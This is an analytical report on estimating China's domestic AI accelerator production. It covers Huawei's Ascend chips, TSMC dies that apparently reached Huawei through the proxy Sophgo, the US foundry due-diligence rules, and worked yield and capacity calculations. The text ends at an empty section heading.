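# Chip smuggling through proxy companies and the estimation of China's own AI chip production

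## What counts as a Chinese-made AI chip

An AI accelerator is a processor package that does the arithmetic for training and running AI models. The American company Nvidia sells more of them than anyone else. The United States restricts which accelerators China may buy, and Chinese companies, led by Huawei, design and sell their own. Both governments care how many accelerators China can make for itself. Huawei's sales are a poor measure of this because Huawei and other Chinese firms have used many foreign parts in their accelerators. Some of those parts allegedly reached them through proxy companies, which buy in their own name for customers barred by export rules.

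The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main accelerator of 2025, shows why it is hard to define a Chinese-made AI chip. TechInsights (2025), a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to find out who made them, announced that August that it had finished its first analyses of one. By October, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025), it had found computing silicon from TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, and components from Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea in several samples. The Korean parts were HBM2E, an older type of memory, according to GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung’*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The samples show that a Huawei accelerator very likely assembled in China can contain computing silicon and memory made elsewhere, but they are too few to establish what share of all 910Cs does.

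### How an accelerator comes together

Huawei designs its own AI chips, as Nvidia does. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, then prints the circuits onto a thin disc of silicon called a wafer and cuts it into rectangles called dies. TSMC makes Nvidia's logic dies, which do the computing. Huawei's come from SMIC, China's leading foundry, and in large numbers from TSMC as well. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) report in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that Huawei is building its own factories, though at the time SMIC handled all its high-volume production in China.

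Memory comes from different companies. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, consists of ordinary memory dies stacked on top of one another. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, explains that the stacks sit right beside the logic die and that thousands of very fine wires join the two. The wires run through an interposer, usually a plate of silicon with copper routing that lies beneath both. A packaging plant mounts the logic die and memory stacks on the interposer and encloses them. Customers buy the finished package, which is what most people mean by "a chip".

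| Step | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | Huawei |
| Logic dies | TSMC | SMIC and TSMC |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Samsung and SK Hynix in the 910C samples that TechInsights opened; Huawei names no maker for its newest memory |
| Packaging | TSMC | Probably a Chinese plant, unconfirmed |

The evidence for the packaging entry is thin. According to heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*, TechInsights saw a package much like TSMC's own in the Ascend 910B, the 910C's predecessor, and suspected a Chinese copy of the technique. The article mentions JCET as a Chinese company that specialises in such work, but it doesn't show that JCET did the packaging.

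Yield is the share of dies that work. It falls quickly as dies get bigger, because defects are spread roughly evenly across a wafer and a larger die is more likely to contain one. A common first approximation of yield is e^(−D×A), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone processor with an area of 137 mm². If 70% of these dies work, D is about 0.0026, and only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work at the same defect density. The same formula gives roughly 18% for a 665 mm² die, the size in the 910C, and 35% for a 400 mm² die. The 70% is an assumption, so these percentages illustrate how yield falls with die size and are not estimates of SMIC's actual yields.

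Packaging has its own yield, and a failed package wastes the working dies and memory inside it. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites a figure of about 75% for the 910C from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The wording is imprecise, but the figure makes most sense as a packaging yield. Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 80%.

The Ascend family runs as follows. Its sizes and memory figures come mostly from Epoch AI.

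| Model | Logic dies | Foundry | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910 (2019) | One, plus a separate die for input and output | TSMC | Four stacks of HBM2 |
| Ascend 910B | One, about 665 mm² | TSMC and SMIC | 64 GB of HBM |
| Ascend 910C | Two 910B dies | TSMC and SMIC | 128 GB of HBM |
| Ascend 950PR | Two, about 400 mm² each | SMIC | 128 GB at 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | Same as the 950PR | SMIC | 144 GB at 4 TB/s, with a 96 GB version |

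Epoch AI thinks the 950 uses smaller dies than the 910C to improve yield, since smaller dies are less likely to have defects. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC, whose yields are lower.

The foundry column matters most for counting, because two 910Cs with the same name and specification may contain dies from different countries, and sales figures count them together. Every Ascend is Chinese if the test is where it was designed. If every part must be Chinese, the 910Cs that TechInsights opened fail, as does any other with Korean memory. The most useful test for estimating the output of China's factories is where the logic dies were made, so domestic production means accelerators whose logic dies came from a foundry in mainland China. The origin of the memory is stated separately because logic and memory come from different factories with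 different limits. A 910C with SMIC dies and Samsung memory is domestic production with foreign memory, while one with TSMC dies does not count.

Different tests for what counts as Chinese-made may explain why the US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 Ascend chips, while Epoch AI's sales data show about 800,000. Epoch AI suggests that the department's figure may cover only accelerators from an entirely Chinese supply chain. Patel and colleagues think it is simply far off. The department has not published its definition, so neither explanation can be confirmed.

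It is harder to tell where the memory comes from in the 950 than in earlier chips. According to *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), a Russian-language article from November 2026, both versions of the 950 use Huawei's own HBM. Epoch AI doubts that the memory in the 950PR is HBM, because in a purported photograph of the package it sits too far from the logic dies for HBM, and its speed fits a cheaper type that CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, could supply. Calling the HBM Huawei's own refers to its design. Tom's Hardware reports in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) that Huawei has no memory factory and does not disclose who makes its HBM, and that no Chinese company can yet produce HBM in volume.

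### The export controls that date the parts

In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which bars suppliers from selling American technology to listed organisations without a licence. It restricted Huawei's access to chip foundries in May 2020, with 120 days' grace, according to Zafar's *TSMC Breaks Silence On Reports It Shipped Advanced AI Chips*. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* reports that TSMC needed an American licence to ship Huawei anything from 15 September 2020. TSMC had made the original Ascend 910 until then.

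These measures named Huawei but left other Chinese designers free to order from TSMC, which made a proxy company useful. Epoch AI writes that Huawei bought roughly $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer; Sophgo denies involvement. According to GMX, TSMC dates the wafers used for the 910C dies to before September 2020. That is hard to reconcile with a purchase in 2024, or with Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, which quotes CSIS as saying that TSMC made the dies for Huawei's shell companies in violation of the controls.

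The rules of October 2022 and October 2023 dealt with finished accelerators. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the 2022 rule limited arithmetic speed and the speed of the links between chips, which blocked Nvidia's A100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had nearly the same arithmetic speed but slower links. The 2023 rule blocked those too. Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20 for China and sold it there until April 2025.

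Memory was controlled last, when the Commerce Department announced restrictions on HBM on 2 December 2024, with full compliance due by 31 December. Patel and colleagues describe a ban on anything more advanced than HBM2E, whereas GMX describes one on HBM2 and above. The difference matters because TechInsights found HBM2E in the 910C. GMX's version fits better with Samsung's rush to ship memory to China before the deadline. Most of that memory was HBM2E, according to Epoch AI, and Samsung would have had little reason to hurry if HBM2E were going to stay legal.

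The cutoff dates show where a chip's parts came from. A TSMC die in an accelerator that Huawei sold in 2025 came either from stock acquired before September 2020 or through another buyer's order. Korean HBM in a package from 2026 came either from 2024 stock or by diversion, meaning that someone sent it to a destination other than the one declared at sale.

### Five quantities that get confused

Much disagreement about China's output comes from people counting different things. Factory capacity is the number of wafers a plant can start processing, usually measured in wafer starts per month. Dies made, packages assembled and accelerators sold are counted at later stages, and each count can differ from the one before it. Computing power available in China is a separate measure that includes foreign accelerators and excludes Chinese ones that haven't been installed.

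A hypothetical batch shows how much the five measures can differ. A Chinese foundry can start 10,000 wafers a month. It uses 6,000 for phone processors and 4,000 for an accelerator with two large dies and eight stacks of memory. Each accelerator wafer holds 80 dies, of which 30% work. The company has only 320,000 memory stacks, enough for 40,000 packages, and 75% of its packages work. It sells 27,000 accelerators, and by the end of the period its customers have installed 25,000 of them in China, each with 0.8 times the peak arithmetic rate of an Nvidia H100.

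| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Factory capacity | given | 10,000 wafer starts per month |
| Dies made | 4,000 × 80 × 30% | 96,000 working dies |
| Packages assembled | 320,000 ÷ 8 × 75% | 30,000 |
| Accelerators sold | 30,000 less 3,000 unsold | 27,000 |
| Computing power available | 25,000 × 0.8 | 20,000 H100-equivalents |

An analyst who knew only the capacity figure and assumed that every wafer went to accelerators and that memory was plentiful would expect 90,000 working packages, three times the true number.

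If half the dies in those packages come from a stock of Taiwanese dies, only 13,500 of the 27,000 accelerators sold are domestic production, so the sales figure is twice the domestic total. But the sales figure understates the output of the foundry, which made 96,000 working dies, while the accelerators sold contain only 54,000 dies of any origin. If all the memory is Korean, every accelerator contains foreign parts.

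If Patel and colleagues' September 2025 forecast was right, something close to this happened that year. They expected SMIC to make nearly 2.5 million dies, enough for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. But they expected Huawei to ship only 805,000 accelerators, 653,000 of them 910Cs, because it didn't have enough HBM. Those accelerators contain about 1.46 million dies, including those made by TSMC.

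Companies' own figures need the same care. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a figure of six million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI notes that he was counting dies, and each Blackwell package holds two, so Nvidia had shipped three million packages. The Chinese designer Cambricon reported making 127,673 units in 2025 and selling 117,436. Even the sales figure includes small embedded chips that no data centre would use, and without them Epoch AI estimates about 110,000 accelerators.

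Epoch AI warns that its data track chips shipped, which are installed later and in some cases may never be used. Satellite images and company disclosures give a partial check on which chips are running. Using these and other evidence, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that one Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, all from 910Bs and 910Cs. This estimate includes any foreign dies in those chips.

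National estimates mix sources even more, so the two below don't measure what Chinese factories can make. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million). Over a third of the central estimate is in data centres abroad that Chinese companies use remotely, and about a sixth is smuggled chips. Chinese-designed accelerators account for 904,000, and ChinaTalk calls all of these "homegrown", including those with TSMC dies. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts China's share of the world's AI computing power since 2022 at about 10%, which also includes both imports and China's own chips.

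### H100-equivalents and their blind spots

One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the peak arithmetic rate of one Nvidia H100, an accelerator that first shipped in 2022. To convert a chip to H100e, Epoch AI divides its peak rate on 8-bit numbers by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. The 910C doesn't natively support this 8-bit format, so Epoch AI compares rates on 16-bit numbers, where the H100's rate is 989 trillion. Published figures for the 910C are 780 to 800 trillion, or about 0.8 H100e. Published 16-bit figures for the 910B vary more, from 280 to 400 trillion. Epoch AI doubles them to get an 8-bit rate, which gives 0.28 to 0.40 H100e.

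Huawei's newer 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which makes it equal to 0.5 H100e. This is less than the 910C, so Huawei's total computing power grows more slowly than the number of chips it makes. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's production will rise from 800,000 units in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026, or nearly 90%. Measured in H100e, it rises from 530,000 to 880,000, or about two thirds.

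The unit also doesn't reflect where a chip's dies were made, so a 910C scores the same with Taiwanese dies as with Chinese ones. Its best-known weakness is that it leaves out memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between memory and logic. A model generating text has to read its stored parameters repeatedly, so a fast processor with slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data. The two versions of the 950 have identical H100e scores, though one moves data two and a half times as fast as the other. Nvidia's H20 has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power, yet ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for running trained models.

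Comparisons between countries also depend on the measure used. Counting only the Ascends that Huawei could build with Chinese HBM in 2026, Epoch AI finds that Nvidia leads nearly 200-fold in arithmetic and 71-fold in memory bandwidth. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index that compares how well chips run models and accounts for memory and the links between chips. By that index, the world's capacity for long, many-step AI tasks grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

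H100e also leaves out software, which can have a large effect on performance even on identical machines. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis measurements of one Nvidia system that produced 1,920 tokens (the fragments of text that models generate) per second per chip under one program and 9,228 under another. Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI therefore expects Ascends to fall short of their H100e scores in practice. ChinaTalk considers the size of the shortfall an open question until someone independent tests the hardware.

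## How TSMC-made dies reached Huawei through an intermediary

To subtract foreign dies from Huawei's sales, analysts need to know how many TSMC dies Huawei obtained and whether it is still getting more. Most of the evidence comes from the Sophgo case. American legislators and analysts believe Sophgo ordered dies from TSMC in its own name and passed them on to Huawei, though the company denies involvement.

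### The orders, the teardown and the blacklist

Huawei could no longer order from TSMC after September 2020, but it was still possible for Sophgo, a little-known company allied with the cryptocurrency mining machine supplier Bitmain, to do so. In an August 2026 letter to the Commerce Department, Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, writes that Sophgo ordered wafers in 2023 and 2024 as if they were for its own products and then diverted them to Huawei. He calls Sophgo Huawei's front company (House Select Committee on China, 2026). Epoch AI mentions purchases only in 2024.

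In October 2024, TechInsights opened an Ascend 910B and found that TSMC had made its logic die. A teardown can identify the foundry, because each foundry's process leaves its own layers and spacings in the silicon, but it can't identify the customer. The die matched one that Sophgo had ordered from TSMC, according to the South China Morning Post's *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor* (2025). TSMC informed Washington in October 2024, as reported in NTD's *US Blacklists Companies, Tightens Export Rules to Prevent Diversion of Chips* (2025). It also suspended shipments to Sophgo, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*.

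Moolenaar dates the discovery of TSMC silicon in the 910C to the same month. But TechInsights did not announce its first analyses of the 910C until August 2025, so the 2024 evidence is about the 910B.

The match between a die in a 910B and a Sophgo order is good evidence that dies ordered in Sophgo's name ended up in a Huawei product. It doesn't show who moved them or what Sophgo's managers knew. If Sophgo's denial is true, someone else must have diverted the dies after TSMC delivered them, or used Sophgo's name to order them. TSMC dates the 910C's dies to before September 2020, but that doesn't explain the match in the 910B.

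On 15 January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, added 14 companies in China and two in Singapore to the Entity List (Federal Register, 2025). Half of the Chinese companies have Sophgo or Sophon in their names. The Singapore companies are Sophgo's unit there and PowerAir. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC cut off PowerAir in early 2025 after an internal investigation raised concerns about possible breaches of export controls. The case against Sophgo is stronger than the one against PowerAir because a die matched a Sophgo order.

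A listing also requires less than a finding of guilt. A committee of government departments can list a company by majority vote if it has "reasonable cause to believe" that the company acts against American interests or might do so, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025). NTD quotes the bureau as saying that these 16 companies supply Chinese public security users and "pose a risk of diversion to Huawei", which is not an accusation that Sophgo had already diverted anything.

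### TSMC's possible penalty

In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay a fine of more than $1 billion, which could be a record, according to Tom's Hardware. American export rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the unauthorised sales. The Commerce Department usually begins with a proposed charging letter, which lists the dates and values of the violations and shows how the department calculated the fine. The company then has 30 days to respond. The department had taken no official action against TSMC when Reuters reported the figure, and 16 months later Moolenaar's letter still described the penalty as potential.

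Two earlier cases show how much such fines can vary. In 2023 Seagate paid $300 million for sending Huawei hard drives worth $1.1 billion, or about 27% of their value. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million for supplying SMIC through its South Korean subsidiary. According to Mondaq's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action*, this was the legal maximum. The maximum is twice the value of the sales, which implies sales of about $126 million. If TSMC sold $500 million of wafers to Sophgo, its maximum fine would be $1 billion, while a fine at Seagate's rate would be about $136 million. The bureau found that Applied Materials had arranged its production to avoid American licences, whereas Tom's Hardware describes TSMC as an unknowing supplier, so the maximum is a poor forecast of TSMC's fine.

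### Why a foundry can miss a proxy

A foundry's customer supplies a layout file describing the shapes on every layer of the chip. The foundry checks that its machines can print those shapes, makes the stencils for printing them, processes the wafers and ships them. It knows who is paying, the die size, the manufacturing process and how many wafers the customer wants. It can't tell from the file who will use the chip, and a customer can submit another company's design as its own.

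The foundry may not know how powerful a customer's chip is. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the rule that followed the Sophgo case, the Bureau of Industry and Security notes that contracts may bar a foundry from analysing a customer's confidential design files, and that performance is hard to judge even with the files. A foundry in that position has to rely on the customer's claims.

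Packaging would give a foundry another chance to notice that a die is meant for an AI accelerator, because HBM beside a large logic die is a strong sign of one. But a foundry that ships its dies unpackaged never sees the memory. Moolenaar attributes Huawei's supply to exports of unpackaged dies. TechInsights suspects that a Chinese plant packaged the 910B, which is consistent with his account.

In October 2023, the Commerce Department required foundries to investigate before shipping if a product would have more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. The Bureau of Industry and Security later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the legal performance limits, and that this warning sign did not help foundries identify them. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and pay a packaging company to build it into something faster. Tom's Hardware says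 only that the Huawei die had tens of billions of transistors, so it may have been above or below the threshold.

Still, TSMC had other clues. The die was nearly five times the size of the Huawei phone processor in Epoch AI's yield example. Chips with that many transistors are hard and expensive to design, and this one came from an obscure company with ties to cryptocurrency mining. If the $500 million figure is right, the order was also very large for a newcomer to such chips. TSMC had also made the original Ascend 910, so it might have been able to compare the two designs if its contracts allowed it.

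These signs look more obvious in hindsight. The bureau itself describes Sophgo as an AI company, and the rules at the time allowed Chinese designers to order AI chips below the performance limits, so a large AI die in Sophgo's name didn't prove wrongdoing. But the size of the die, the size of the order and Sophgo's lack of a track record together gave TSMC good reason to ask more questions than it apparently did.

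### How many dies Huawei obtained

Huawei reportedly obtained a stockpile of TSMC-made Ascend dies before deliveries stopped in late 2024. In March 2025 CSIS, citing government officials, put the stockpile at more than two million dies. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues put it at more than 2.9 million and noted that the dies fit both the 910B and the 910C.

Both figures are hard to check. TSMC was working with the Commerce Department on the case, so officials may have seen its order records, but outsiders can't tell what the officials counted. Patel and colleagues' figure is SemiAnalysis's own estimate. The $500 million wafer figure also comes from SemiAnalysis, which Moolenaar's letter cites, so the letter isn't independent evidence for it. The reported penalty of $1 billion, twice that amount, is consistent with the figure, but one number may have been based on the other.

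A rough calculation can show whether these numbers are compatible. If Huawei's proxy paid $10,000 per wafer, an illustrative price, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers. About 80 dies of 665 mm² fit on a wafer, so Huawei would receive 4 million dies, including defective ones. Getting 2 million working dies would require a yield of 50%, and getting 2.9 million would require about 73%. Under the yield formula, these yields correspond to about 0.0010 and 0.0005 defects per square millimetre. Epoch AI's illustrative figure for SMIC is 0.0026, which is about 2.5 to 5.5 times as high. Both estimates are possible, but the higher one requires a much better yield or a lower wafer price. At $7,000 per wafer, 2.9 million working dies would require a yield of only about 51%.

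The next table converts both estimates into accelerators, assuming that all the dies work and go into 910Cs. It uses the 75% packaging yield reported for the 910C and counts each one as 0.8 H100e.

| | CSIS, March 2025 | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC-made dies | 2.0 million | 2.9 million |
| 910Cs started | 1.0 million | 1.45 million |
| Working 910Cs | 750,000 | about 1.09 million |
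| Computing power | 600,000 H100e | 870,000 H100e |

Even the lower figure exceeds the 530,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's 2025 production. But Huawei used the dies over more than one year and put some of them in 910Bs, so the table shows what the stockpile could yield in total, not what it added in any one year. The two estimates differ by about 340,000 working 910Cs, which is over 40% of the 805,000 accelerators that Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship in 2025. The choice between them can therefore change an estimate of domestic production a great deal.

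### The foundry due-diligence rule of January 2025

The rule came out with the blacklisting of Sophgo, and companies had to comply from 31 January 2025. It applies to foundries and to the companies that package and test chips for others. Its main change is that a foundry can no longer accept a customer's description of an advanced chip. As the Bureau of Industry and Security explains it, a foundry goes through the following steps:

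1. It checks whether the chip is an advanced logic chip. This means any logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a finer one, or with transistors that aren't flat. Dies for the Ascend 910B and 910C fall well within this.
2. If so, it must presume that the chip is a restricted AI chip for data centres. The foundry then needs an American licence to export it to any country.
3. It looks for grounds to set the presumption aside. There are three:
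   - The designer is one that the American government trusts.
   - The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted destinations, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
   - A packaging company on an approved list does the packaging and gives the same attestation.
4. If none of these applies, the foundry must treat the chip as restricted.

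The rule has two categories of trusted designer. The government has vetted the "approved" designers, and its original list had 33, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek. "Authorised" designers have had less scrutiny. They must have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain other countries, mostly American allies, and can't have a parent company based in China, Macau or another restricted country. They must also give the foundry information about themselves, and the foundry passes it to the bureau every quarter. Until 13 April 2026 any designer that met these conditions counted as authorised. After that date a designer also had to apply for approved status, and its authorised status lasted only 180 days from the application.

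The foundry has to fill in a vetting form for each authorised designer. The form covers whether the company is genuine, whether it or anyone else in the deal is on a government blacklist, and whether there are signs of diversion, such as a freight forwarder as the final destination or a buyer who pays too much. If an answer raises a concern that the foundry can't resolve, it has to investigate before going ahead.

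Foundries estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors the process can fit in a square millimetre, then adding up the dies in the package, so they don't have to rely on the customer's word. At roughly 90 million transistors per square millimetre for a 7-nanometre process, the 137 mm² phone processor counts as about 12 billion transistors, well under the limit of 30 billion. The 665 mm² Ascend die counts as about 60 billion, twice the limit. Splitting the design into two 330 mm² dies doesn't help, because together in one package they still count as about 59 billion. The limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029, but only for packages without HBM.

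Under this rule, TSMC would have needed a licence to fill Sophgo's order, because Sophgo is based in China and so couldn't be a trusted designer, and its die exceeds the transistor limit whoever packages it. The rule is less certain to stop a proxy with hidden Chinese owners that is based in Taiwan or an allied country. Such a company could have qualified as an authorised designer by passing the foundry's vetting, especially before April 2026, because until then it didn't have to apply to the government.

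### Whether the rule still applied

The rule had a legal weakness. It set out which chips foundries should presume restricted, but the worldwide export licence requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, issued the same month. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and wouldn't enforce it in the meantime. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) in July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that this had accidentally removed the licence requirement on which the foundry rule depended, so foundries could once again make advanced chips for unvetted intermediaries in countries such as Singapore or Malaysia.

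The bureau issued guidance on related licence requirements on 31 May and 17 June 2026, but according to Warren neither document mentioned the problem with the foundry rule. She noticed that the bureau first uploaded the June document under a filename containing "fdd", the initials of the foundry due-diligence rule, and later renamed it. The filename suggests that officials may have had the rule in mind, but it doesn't show what they decided. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, testified in July that supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would break American rules. Warren complained that he hadn't confirmed that the bureau was enforcing the worldwide licence requirement, which was meant to catch such companies before anyone knew they were fronts.

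In a letter of 6 August 2026, Moolenaar asked the bureau to make clear that the foundry rule still applied. He suggested that it either issue guidance saying so or formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and write a separate worldwide licence requirement for foundries and packaging companies. He was less alarmed than Warren, writing that, as far as his committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule since it took effect, and that many companies already read it as binding. But he worried that a foundry could later decide that the rule no longer applied, or use the ambiguity as a defence.

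In November 2026 the bureau did roughly what he had proposed in his second option. A new rule, effective 19 November, rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and requires a licence worldwide for certain advanced chips from foundries and packaging companies unless the designer is approved or authorised, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Under the January 2025 rule, a Chinese company could still order a smaller advanced chip without a licence if a foundry or approved packaging company vouched for its transistor count. The new rule removes that option for designers that have headquarters or parent companies in China, unless they are approved or authorised, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026).

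TSMC appears to have reacted quickly. UDN's Chinese-language report *美國核准AI晶片銷陸引爆國會調查 台積電對陸先進製程訂單踩煞車* cites Reuters' sources as saying that TSMC told affected Chinese customers to pause orders on 16-nanometre and finer processes until they had an American licence. TSMC told UDN it doesn't comment on market rumours and will follow the rules. The Vanguard USA relays a Nikkei Asia report that the company has also held some shipments to designers outside China while it checks whether they comply.

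### Evidence of proxy orders after 2024

Patel and colleagues make the most specific claim that Huawei still uses proxies at TSMC. In September 2025 they wrote that they believed TSMC was making Huawei's network switches, which join accelerators into large systems, and its Kunpeng 930, a general-purpose processor for data centres. They think Huawei ordered the switches through shell companies and was stockpiling them. They say the Kunpeng uses TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which is more advanced than the one used for the Ascends. They call the evidence of continued shell-company orders ample, but much of their case is a statement of belief, and they don't trace an order from TSMC to Huawei the way the Sophgo match did.

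Warren cites a June 2026 Politico report that the gap in the foundry rule may be letting an unknown number of advanced chips reach Beijing. This describes an opportunity, not a known shipment. Moolenaar asked the bureau whether it had uncovered any such diversion, which suggests that his committee had no confirmed case. His statement that foundries had followed the rule is only weak evidence against continued orders. TSMC believed it was supplying Sophgo in 2024, and a foundry that follows every step can still be deceived about who owns its customer.

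TSMC's conduct is somewhat better evidence that large orders have become harder to place. It stopped supplying Sophgo and PowerAir, and since January 2025 it has had a direct legal reason to look closely at any large advanced die. Patel and colleagues themselves forecast in September 2025 that Huawei's die stockpile would run out within nine months, so they did not expect Huawei to refill it with new TSMC dies.

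Estimates of Chinese output depend on which chips a proxy buys. If Huawei gets new Ascend dies from TSMC, some accelerators that look domestic aren't, and an estimate that subtracts only the 2024 stockpile will overstate what SMIC made. Switches and processors add no foreign logic dies to the accelerator count, but buying them from TSMC frees SMIC wafers that Huawei would otherwise need for them, and Patel and colleagues think this leaves more capacity for Ascends. Those Ascends are domestic production, but SMIC could make fewer of them if the TSMC orders stopped. Legal TSMC orders from other Chinese companies have the same effect. Patel and colleagues give the example of phone makers such as Xiaomi and Oppo, whose processors would otherwise compete for capacity at SMIC. If TSMC's reported pause in November 2026 lasts and covers such customers, some of that demand could move to SMIC and leave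 it with fewer wafers for accelerators.

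## Estimating how many logic dies SMIC can make

SMIC doesn't say how many Ascend dies it makes, so analysts work out a number from the wafers that pass through its factories:

working dies = wafer starts × share given to AI chips × dies per wafer × yield

Analysts then allow for the months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. The number of dies per wafer follows from geometry and is nearly certain. The other three inputs are estimates, and their errors multiply, so an analyst who sets all three 30% too high gets 2.2 times the true number.

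### From wafers to working dies

Advanced chips come from wafers 300 mm across. A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer is

N = πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

where d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The part before the minus sign divides the area of the wafer by the area of the die. The part after it removes the dies that the round edge cuts off. For the 665 mm² Ascend die this gives 106 − 26, or about 80. The formula ignores the narrow gaps that the saw needs between dies, so the true number may be slightly lower.

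Yield is e^(−D×A), as earlier, where D is defect density and A is die area. Engineers usually state D in defects per square centimetre, so the 0.0026 per square millimetre in Epoch AI's phone chip example becomes 0.26. At that density, the yield for a 665 mm² die is 18%, which gives about 14 working dies per wafer. At 0.10 defects per square centimetre, the yield is 51%, or about 41 working dies per wafer.

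| Step | 0.10 defects per cm² | 0.26 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts per month | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| Given to Ascend (5%) | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| Wafers per year | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| Working dies per wafer | 41 | 14 |
| Working dies per year | 1.1 million | 0.4 million |

All these inputs are illustrative. The 45,000 is Patel and colleagues' estimate of SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and finer at the end of 2025. The 0.26 is based on Epoch AI's assumed phone chip yield, and 0.10 is a guess at what a more mature process might achieve. The 5% is a test of Patel and colleagues' claim that a single-digit share of SMIC's wafers could yield more than a million dies. The claim holds at 0.10, but at 0.26 SMIC would have to use about 13% of its wafers for Ascend to reach a million.

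The yield formula is probably too pessimistic for large dies. It assumes that defects fall at random, but they tend to cluster, so several often land on the same die and leave more of the other dies working. Murphy's formula, a common alternative that allows for clustering, gives 18 working dies per wafer at a defect density of 0.26, up from 14. A designer can also switch off the faulty part of a die and sell the rest as a slower chip. The wide range of published speeds for the 910B is consistent with this. However, the yield formula ignores the loss of dies that have no defects but run too slowly or use too much power.

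### Why Huawei shrank the die

The Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 mm² each, while the 910C has two of 665 mm² each. Applying the same formulas to the same 27,000 wafers a year shows how many more of the smaller dies SMIC could make.

| | 665 mm² (910C) | 400 mm² (950) |
|---|---|---|
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Working dies per wafer at 0.10 | 41 | 96 |
| Working dies per wafer at 0.26 | 14 | 51 |
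| Working dies per year at 0.10 | 1.1 million | 2.6 million |
| Working dies per year at 0.26 | 0.4 million | 1.4 million |

The smaller die has 60% of the area, but SMIC would get 2.3 times as many working dies at the lower defect density and 3.6 times as many at the higher one, so a small die helps more when the process is worse. This supports Epoch AI's view that Huawei shrank the dies to improve yield. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also presents smaller dies with advanced packaging as China's route to reasonable yields and large volumes.

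Huawei could have put the same amount of silicon into one 800 mm² die instead of two 400 mm² dies. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, a wafer would then yield about 8 working dies. The same wafer yields 25 working pairs of 400 mm² dies, because the factory can test the dies before packaging, so a defect wastes 400 mm² of silicon instead of 800 mm².

Huawei gives up computing power in return, since a 950 is worth 0.5 H100e and a 910C about 0.8. A wafer of 950 dies still provides more computing power than a wafer of 910C dies, but by less than the number of dies suggests. Before packaging losses, it gives about 24 H100e against 16 at the lower defect density, and 13 against 6 at the higher.

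The comparison assumes that SMIC makes both dies with the same number of defects per square centimetre, which may be wrong. SMIC makes the 950 on N+3, a denser successor to its 7-nanometre-class N+2 process. Epoch AI gives N+3 a density of 113 million transistors per square millimetre, and finer patterns are harder to print. If N+2 has 0.10 defects per square centimetre, the 950's advantage in computing power per wafer disappears once N+3 reaches about 0.19.

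### The months between wafer and chip

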